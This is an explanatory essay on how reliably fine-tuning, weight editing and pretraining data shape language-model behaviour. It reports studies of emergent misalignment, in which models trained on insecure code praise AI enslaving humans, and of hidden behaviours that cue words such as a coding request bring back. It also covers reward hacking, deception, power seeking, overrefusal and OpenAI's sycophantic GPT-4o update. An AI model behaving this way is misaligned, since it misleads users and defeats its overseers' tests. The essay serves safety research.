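Experiments on bad training data suggest that fine-tuning can have much larger effects than the evidence so far implies. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer harmless questions unrelated to programming with violent advice, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations that AI enslave humans. It gave such answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

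The control experiments count against the idea that training on insecure code merely removed a thin cover of safety training. Training models to comply with harmful requests removes such a cover directly, but it did not make them broadly malicious. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused explicitly harmful requests. Pretrained models with no safety training also became misaligned after learning insecure code, but not after learning secure code.

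In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers got an effect similar to that of insecure code by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested, with models as large as the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5. For the two Qwen families, the researchers trained only a small set of additional weights, so a small change to the weights can evidently change behaviour a great deal.

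Work on the mechanism suggests how both kinds of result could be true. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises studies that found "persona features", patterns of internal activity associated with a type of character, and showed that these features help cause the effect. It also cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that models learn to adopt a generally bad character more easily than they learn to write bad code while otherwise staying good. On this account, a model has already learned about bad characters from the many villains in its pretraining data, and fine-tuning need only make that learning more likely to guide its answers.

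*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support. The researchers could use a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found that the fine-tuning shifted internal activity in partly similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. So what the model had learned earlier influenced how the misalignment spread.

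If this is right, "change or cover" is a poor choice of alternatives, because fine-tuning can leave nearly all the old learning in place and still change which parts of it the model uses across many subjects. That weakens the argument that later fixes achieve little because they leave pretraining mostly intact. It also supports Boiten's warning that correcting one error can change behaviour elsewhere.

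Deliberately bad data is an unusual fix, and Minder and colleagues (2026), cited in the same summary, argue that training on only narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Developers normally mix narrow data with ordinary material, and the effect of that mixing is important for reliability.

### Who can bring a failure back

Many arguments about fine-tuning confuse whether retraining can restore the old behaviour with whether that behaviour appears in normal use. Deeb and Roger separate these questions, listing retraining as a test of what remains in the weights and plain questioning as a test of how often the model accidentally reveals information it was meant to unlearn. They add that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach.

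Suppose retraining could bring back the airline chatbot's false fare rule in six steps, but the rule never appears in a million customer conversations. Customers can't retrain the model, so the fix is highly reliable for them. The change to the weights may be superficial, but that alone is no reason to expect failures when customers use the chatbot.

The answer changes if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. A claim that it won't help with weapons has to hold even when people do so. In engineering terms, the operating envelope has grown. The ability to withstand such retraining is usually called tamper resistance, and the results on refusals and unlearning suggest that it is hard to achieve. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes alignment as vulnerable to malicious fine-tuning.

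Fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes, which companies that sell fine-tuning have to count as ordinary use, can make it give more harmful answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data contained nothing harmful. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on maths raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma hardly changed in any of the three cases. When the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, Llama-2's rate after the summarising task was 3.2%, and its summarising improved almost as much.

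A hidden behaviour can also return without any retraining. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models trained on insecure code by fine-tuning them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard tests, but they still gave malicious answers when a prompt contained cues from the earlier training, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

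Mixing good and bad data from the start gave the same pattern. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when they included a coding instruction. In another experiment, a model trained on normal cooking data mixed with 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave one 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

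Nobody would describe a question about fishing as an attack. The fix covered the bad behaviour, and some perfectly normal inputs uncovered it. How much this matters depends on who uses the model. If the GPT-4o figures applied to real work, and a share $s$ of tasks contained the coding cue, the failure rate would be at most

$$q = 0.004\,(1-s) + 0.223\,s.$$

The rate is about 0.6% for an airline with the cue in 1% of its conversations, and about 11% for a programming assistant with the cue in half of them. The eight questions were chosen to bring out misalignment, so real rates would probably be lower, but the two users' rates would still differ.

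### Deciding experiments

Testing whether further training can restore a behaviour after a fix requires three models: one that has the behaviour, one that had it until the fix, and one that never learned it. The experimenter would give all three the same further training, continue past the first few steps, and record how quickly the behaviour appears in each. If the repaired model learned the behaviour no faster than the model that never had it, then the fix removed the behaviour, as far as that kind of training can show. Jain and colleagues came close to this test in their experiments with stories. It would be hard to run on a large commercial model, because the third model would require a second pretraining run.

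Ordinary reliability calls for the usual before-and-after comparison on randomly sampled tasks, with no further training of either version. This gives the right average, but it can easily miss a failure that depends on a rare cue. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains such a cue, and the model fails on 22.3% of those and never otherwise. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain no failures about half the time, since

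$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.223)^{3000} \approx 0.51.$$

If the developer picked 20 conversations containing the cue, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be over 99%. So it makes sense to test a second sample of prompts that resemble the data behind the original fault. For a chatbot that learned its fare rules from an old policy page, those might be questions that use the page's wording and layout. A developer who doesn't know which data caused the fault will have to guess the cue, which is hard when it is something as unexpected as a fishing trip.

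## How far a fix reaches and what else it changes

When a customer complains that an airline's chatbot misquoted the bereavement fare, the airline learns about one conversation, but not how many other wordings cause the same mistake. A developer might correct only the reported wording and leave most of the failure mode in place, or remove the whole failure mode and make the answers about luggage worse. In the growth formula, a fix that misses most of the failure mode has a low fix effectiveness, $d$, and damage elsewhere counts as new failures, $\lambda_{\text{new}}$. Both are easiest to measure for a very small fix, such as changing a single fact.

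### Editing a single fact

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) changes a fact in a language model by calculating new weights for one layer. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) groups ROME and its successor MEMIT as "locate-then-edit" methods, which find where the model seems to store a fact and then change the weights there.

ROME treats part of the layer as a lookup table. When the model reads the name of the photographer Grete Stern, its internal activity forms a list of numbers, $k_*$, known as a key. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, $W$, and the result carries what the model associates with her. The engineer works out the result $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the weights to

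$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by the same correction, scaled by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit leaves the output for another key unchanged only if this overlap with Grete Stern's key is zero, so it is more local when the model's keys are more distinct.

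Researchers usually apply three tests to an edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with Stern's marriage. The edited model should answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom she married. It should give the same answer when the question is rephrased. It should also still give 1859 as the year of London's clock tower, an unrelated fact. Editing researchers call success on the edited question "reliability", which is much narrower than what engineers mean by the word.

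Published methods score about 96% on the edited question, but Yang and colleagues found that the usual test is too easy. Before each new token, it gives the model the correct beginning of the answer, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. It also stops the model when its answer is as long as the correct one, so it misses any errors the model would have added after that. If the model gets the first of four tokens wrong but gets the other three right when shown the correct beginning, the test awards 75%, although a customer would have received a wrong answer.

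When Yang and colleagues let edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat write and finish their own answers, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. ROME's score fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on the study's questions and from 74.4% to 41.1% on rephrased versions. Unrelated facts mostly survived a single edit, but the edits often didn't work even when the same question was reworded.

### A thousand edits

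An airline would have more than one fact to correct, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, average success dropped to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

The overlap between keys suggests why. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated fact by 5% of the size of a full correction. If the shifts point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 1,000 edits it is

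$$0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$$

times the size of a full correction. Nobody meant to edit that fact, but the layer's output for it has moved further than a deliberate edit would have moved it. Real networks are messier than this, and methods differ greatly in how long they last. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME scored zero on both its earlier edits and unrelated facts by the 25th edit, on two models. On one of those models, MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, still had perfect scores at every recorded stage.

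A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that leave the layer's output the same for a sample of keys the engineer wants to protect. *FedAlphaEdit* notes that a finite sample can't represent every key, so the protection is approximate and unintended changes accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that AlphaEdit withstood more edits than rival methods before the model's general abilities collapsed. All the methods in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also declined in the long run.

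*HiEdit* (2026) reports more encouraging results. After 10,000 edits with its new method, a model performed about as well as the unedited model on most tests of general ability, while models edited with rival methods mostly declined sharply after 5,000 edits. The researchers were testing their own method, but their results suggest that collapse isn't inevitable at the scale an airline would need.

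*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) looked for damage that the three standard tests would miss. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, then gave it documents about facts that hadn't been edited. When the edits were made with a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, stayed at 62.75%. But its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% on questions that each came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. With MEMIT, it fell to 45.4%. In a separate test of how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy in such conflicts, random changes of a similar size to the weights did almost no harm.

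If a chatbot consults a current fare page, editing its weights could make it worse at using that page. Anand's test was deliberately harsh, though, since most questions don't come with two bad documents.

Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits. They still scored perfectly on the edited facts, and their scores on unrelated facts looked normal, so a developer who ran only the three standard tests would have missed the damage and released the model. One of the three combinations used AlphaEdit, which is hard to reconcile with how well that method held up elsewhere. Anand used a smaller sample of keys than the published setting, which may have hurt its performance.

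### Repairs with a guarantee

Weight editing offers no assurance beyond its test results. In provable repair, by contrast, an engineer specifies conditions a network must meet, and software either finds new weights that meet them all or proves that no permitted change to the weights would do so.

The simplest version changes only the last layer of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn each image $x_i$ into a fixed list of numbers, $h(x_i)$, and the last layer gives each label a score by multiplying that list by the label's weights. For the correct label $y_i$ to win by a margin $m$, the weights must satisfy

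$$(w_{y_i} - w_j)\cdot h(x_i) \ge m \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

These conditions are linear in the weights, so standard optimisation software can look for the smallest change that satisfies all of them. With ten labels, correcting 100 images takes 900 inequalities. The engineer can also build a regression test into the repair by including 10,000 images that the network already classifies correctly, which adds 90,000 inequalities. If the software finds a solution, every listed image will get the right label, but the guarantee doesn't cover other images.

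For some networks, a fix can cover a whole region of inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. Many classifiers are made of linear pieces, and a condition that holds at the corners of a piece holds throughout it, so an engineer only has to enforce the condition at the corners. The number of pieces can grow enormously with the network's size and the region's number of dimensions, so the method works best for small networks or simple regions.

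The same inequalities could in principle fix a language model's answer to one exact prompt, one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token answer needs about two million inequalities. If the last layer has 4,096 weights for each token in the vocabulary, the software would have to set about 410 million weights. The guarantee would cover only that wording of the prompt. To extend it to every way of asking about bereavement fares, somebody would have to describe them all as a set of inequalities, and nobody knows how to do that.

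### Ten failures and a search for fixes

Developers more often want to fix a model's tendency than a fact it has learned. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that fine-tuned models to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for fixes to ten failures in small open models of 2 to 7 billion weights.

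Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received its scores. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Most of their methods used supervised fine-tuning on example answers or training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 63% of the methods added something to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

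The researchers scored each fix by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

When the score is a success rate, $d$ is the same as fix effectiveness. If a fix raises success from 60% to 92%, the failure rate falls from 40% to 8%, and $d$ is 0.8. Each failure had three to five tests, whose scores the researchers combined with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

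| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---:|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it represents as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% |
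| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best fixes had an effectiveness of roughly 0.26 to 0.96, after very little training. These figures are probably somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy attempts (about 150 for most failures). They also depend on the method. For sycophancy, ordinary fine-tuning never closed more than 6% of the gap. Adding self-distillation, which here trains a model to answer under pressure as it would without it, raised this to 18.7%.

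Chen and colleagues checked the fixes for each failure on a test that the agents had never seen, and the top-scoring method improved on the original model in all ten cases. They also ran a conversational audit, in which another model invents scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The prompt-injection fix lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to 1. The deception fix lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, although the two fixes had done almost equally well on their own tests.

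How far a fix reached depended heavily on how many tests the agents were trying to improve. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one test, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, so the model got worse on one of them. Three teams working on jailbreaks with one test each had similar results. This finding is discouraging for a developer who fine-tunes on last month's complaints and then checks the result against similar complaints. But it is also useful, because the teams that had to improve several different tests at once found fixes that carried over.

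A model can also pass safety tests by refusing more often. In the jailbreak experiments, some rejected methods left a model answering as few as 6% of harmless requests. In another experiment, agents spent a week trying to reduce ten safety problems at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The researchers rejected the version that scored highest on their combined measure, at 48, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored 21.6. For an airline that counts unnecessary refusals as failures, those refusals would cancel some of the stronger fix's benefit.

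All ten failures have public tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research of that kind will contain undetected errors, especially the kinds human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

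### Cases that get worse

An overall score can rise while many individual answers get worse. The negative flip rate measures this directly. It is the share of all cases that a system got right before an update and wrong after it:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases right before and wrong after}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Suppose an update raises a chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 92%. In 5% of cases a wrong answer becomes right, and in 3% a right answer becomes wrong, so

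$$90 - 3 + 5 = 92.$$

The system now fails on 8% of cases, including 3% that it handled correctly before (the negative flip rate). These new failures are more than a third of all failures.

For some users, this update only makes the chatbot worse. Suppose the airline's staff had already learned which questions the chatbot got wrong and were answering those themselves. The chatbot handled only the other 90% of questions and got them all right. After the update, it gets 87 out of every 90 of those right, and the airline gains nothing from the questions the update fixed until its staff find out which ones they can hand back.

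A drop in accuracy gives the minimum negative flip rate, though not its exact value. If accuracy on a fixed set of questions falls by 10 points, at least 10% of the answers went from right to wrong. On 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Chen and colleagues found that the selected fixes for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lowered scores by 9.5 to 12 points, so the minimum number of new errors per fix ranged from 19 to 24. The fix for reward hacking lowered the score on 200 school maths problems by 10 points, which means at least 20 new errors.

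An unchanged score doesn't show whether any answers changed. Anand's fine-tuned model kept exactly the same MMLU score, which could mean that no answers changed or that as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Claude found fixes for all ten failures in the automated study, but IFEval scores fell in every case, so Anthropic's description of the fixes as found "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. The fixes passed the researchers' check because it compared the margins of error of the old and new scores, and at this sample size it would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse but couldn't show that capability was unchanged. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would have fallen about once in a thousand times. The results aren't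 independent, since they share prompts and some share a model, but the pattern is still hard to put down to luck.

Comparing the answers to each prompt before and after the fix would be a more sensitive check than comparing the two overall scores. Suppose 25 of the 200 answers got worse and 5 got better, so the score fell by 10 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 3,000 times.

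### When a better part makes a worse system

A fix can also improve a model but harm the system that uses it. Wang and Machida, in *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, call retraining imperfect if it does not benefit the system as a whole. Sometimes the retrained model is simply worse, perhaps because its new data were badly chosen. In other cases, which they call entangled enhancement, the model improves but a second model that depends on its output does not.

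Wang and Machida's later paper, *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*, gives two examples. In one, they used a model that estimates distance from two camera images and another that uses those estimates to find cars. A new version of the distance model reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the system's score for locating cars fell from 44.75 to 42.62, even though they had retrained the car detector on the new estimates. The new version was more accurate within ten metres but less accurate beyond twenty, and most cars were far away.

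In the other experiment, researchers replaced a model that prepared social media posts for a classifier. The new model was slightly more accurate when tested alone, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. The drop was much larger for posts about crime, from 91.7% to 86.0%, so at least 5.7% of those posts had been classified correctly before the change and were misclassified after it. Both experiments changed more than routine retraining would, one by using a different measure of error and the other by using a different kind of network.

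An operator could respond by retraining less often. Wang and Machida compare a progressive policy, which retrains either model when it falls below its standard, with a conservative one, which waits until the system's final output falls below its standard. They treat the system as moving at random between four states, defined by whether each of the two models meets its standard. In their first paper, drift takes the upstream model, whose output the downstream model uses, below standard after 80 days on average, and the downstream model after 40. Retraining the upstream model while the system still works takes 20 days on average and breaks the downstream model a quarter of the time.

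With these and the other assumed values, the equations give a system that meets its standard 74.5% of the time under the progressive policy and 72.5% under the conservative one. However, the system also fails more often under the progressive policy, about every 50 days compared with every 55. If nothing else changes, the progressive policy keeps the system at its standard for more of the time until about two-thirds of these upstream retrainings break the downstream model.

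Wang and Machida had to assume the values because they found little published evidence on how quickly drift degrades real systems. They usually found the same trade-off with a later model that allows for more regular retraining times. After measuring the rates in its own system, an operator could use either model to plan retraining.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how changes that look good individually can combine badly. By early May 2025, a year after launching the model, the company had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. One of them reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update made the model flatter people and also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

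The update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users can prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

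Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because of the evaluation results and the users' reactions, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

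By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick, temporary way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old weights was maintenance even on the strictest definition, and it presumably also removed whatever the update had improved.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Chen and colleagues' later results suggest that sycophancy is also hard to train away, since their agents made less progress on it than on any other failure.

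### Whether fixes can be local and tested

A single weight edit to a neural network usually leaves unrelated facts unchanged, so Boiten's claim that nobody can make a local correction is too strong. Fixing one problem also didn't generally bring back another when Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten safety problems together. Of 340 versions of the 32-billion-weight model, 116 improved on all ten problems, and only two versions made any of them significantly worse.

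A fix can cause damage where nobody expects it. Anand's edits affected how a model judged documents, and fine-tuning against deception made another model worse at following instructions. Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case. These effects are common enough that a developer shouldn't assume a small fix is local. The researchers Zohra and Johnson interviewed also found that their tools could reveal a fault without showing its cause, so a developer often can't predict which other behaviour a fix will disturb.

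Regression tests on randomly sampled conversations can still catch common damage without such a prediction. If an update breaks 3% of cases, a sample of 100 will very probably include at least one. To be equally likely to catch a regression that affects one conversation in 10,000, testers would need a sample of about 30,000.

Somebody still has to recognise that the new answer is worse. In OpenAI's trial, real users asked their own questions, so the company didn't have to choose what to ask. But it judged the answers partly by whether users liked them, so flattery could count as a success. A larger trial scored the same way would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

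## Is a property built in during training more reliable than one added later?

A fix to a finished model can suppress the old behaviour without removing it, and can disrupt other behaviour. A developer might avoid both problems by teaching the right behaviour during pretraining, leaving less to fix later. People who think reliability depends only on design and training predict that this approach will work better than any later repair. Several research groups have tested the prediction by pretraining models from scratch on different data, giving them much the same later training, and then trying to make them misbehave.

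Pretraining is expensive, so the models in these tests are small. Training a property in early also usually involves far more data than adding it later. If one model is trained on ten billion words about safety during pretraining and another on ten million afterwards, the first may do better simply because it had more data.

### Keeping the bad examples

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early comparison using models with only 124 million weights and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. In the most successful method, software scored each sentence of the training text, for example for offensiveness, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. When the researchers had it write, they started it off with the "good" marker. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared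 with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models that were half or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and used feedback only for the rest. In a test for leaks of personal information, the model with feedback throughout produced about 1.3 items per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for the model that started halfway and 2.3 for the one that started at nine-tenths. Using feedback throughout reduced performance slightly on general language tests and more on writing working code. The leak comparison doesn't separate timing from quantity, since the models that started later also had only a half or a tenth as much feedback. Korbak and colleagues concluded that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model gets.

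In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with models of 1.7 billion weights. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst material into refusals and moral lessons, and scattered a warning tag through text that was still harmful. When the trained model writes, software can look one token ahead and drop any continuation that the model associates with the tag.

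A comparison model learned from ordinary web text, without the early lessons given to the other model. Both models then had nearly the same instruction and safety training, after which both refused almost all harmful requests. Testing only at that stage would have shown no benefit from the early lessons. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths, after which the comparison model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. They repeated the experiment with different pretraining data to see which parts of the data helped.

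| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Introducing the tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, left the rate at about 30%. The safety-trained model did about as well as the ordinary one on standard benchmarks. These results are good evidence that what a model learns early can survive later training that erodes shallow refusals. But the early safety training used about 100 billion tokens, far more than the safety fine-tuning, so the late method again had much less data.

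Removing harmful text from the training data without replacing it made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much better results with filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where they wanted a model to lack certain knowledge. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, leaving out documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They compared filtering with a later fix called circuit breaking, which trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text.

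Each question on the test had four possible answers, and always choosing the longest one scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about equally well, and filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

Filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier methods applied at later stages had withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A filtered model serves as the control in a relearning test because it never had the knowledge and must learn all of it from the new data.

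This evidence strongly supports early intervention, at least for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The protection isn't permanent, since the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors and a determined attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than processor time. The research datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

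An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so combining an early and a late method gave broader protection. No combination withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together. An airline could likewise keep an outdated fare policy out of its chatbot's training data, but the chatbot would still repeat the policy if its search function retrieved the old page.

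This weakness can be useful for a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer could let trusted biologists, but no one else, consult hazardous documents through the model. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why filtering helped here but hurt in the earlier experiment. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't produce it, whereas a tendency such as obeying harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. A model may even need examples of harmful behaviour in its training data to recognise and avoid it. They call this speculation, but it fits both sets of results. If they're right, filtering could keep a false fare rule out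 of a chatbot but probably wouldn't stop the chatbot from agreeing with mistaken customers.

It is unclear how well filtering would work on the largest models. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they found that filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. *DETER* (2026) reports that their method still worked when some labels were wrong, given enough pretraining. The trend with model size is encouraging, but a far larger model might be able to infer missing facts from the remaining data.

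### How early is early enough

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to shape how a model tends to behave by changing the text about AI in its training data. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might act treacherously when told that it is an AI assistant. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and a third on ordinary text in which about 1% of the tokens came from invented documents about AIs that faced a temptation and behaved well.

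Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model chose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model trained on the invented documents 9%. On separate questions that none of the documents had covered, the model trained on the invented documents chose the bad action 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary model. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had barely any preference. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the model a preference for the first time, which is easier than reversing an existing one.

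All the models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. Training on the invented documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by two to four percentage points. The early and late training covered mostly different subjects, so the results don't quite show the effect of timing alone. Most of the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, while the invented documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, which the questions tested.

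*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises an idea from Marks and colleagues (2026) that may explain why the effect lasts. In their account, a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Documents about trustworthy AIs would give post-training a better character to select.

The result that fits least well with the view that lessons must come early is from Tice and colleagues. They took a model that had finished its 550 billion tokens of ordinary training and trained it on one billion more, half of them from the invented documents. After post-training, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many such documents, spread throughout its training. So even after a model has gone on sale, its developer could get most of the benefit by adding a short stage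 of training to a saved copy of the pretrained model and repeating the post-training.

Introducing safety material at the start of pretraining may not be best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing on models of 1.7 billion weights, using the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags from the earlier safety experiments. They pretrained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens before adding the safety material, and one more model on safe text throughout. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that got the material after 20% or 60% were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the one that never got it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% gave the best result. Starting at 0% was best only when the software used the warning tags to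 choose between continuations.

Average benchmark scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%. The model trained on safety material from the beginning scored highest, so starting early didn't obviously hurt performance. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety material, but those trained on more weren't consistently safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from safety material once it has a basic grasp of language and the world, but they haven't tested this.

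The order of training can matter at later stages too. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 received corrective training either before or after the kind of narrow, harmful fine-tuning that makes models broadly malicious. Training on correct financial and medical advice was among the most effective remedies when it came afterwards. When it came first, however, a model then trained on risky financial advice behaved worse than one given no corrective training beforehand. Other kinds of early training did help on average. Correcting a model afterwards has its own weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated their repair with a second source of harmless conversations, the model again passed ordinary tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained a coding cue.

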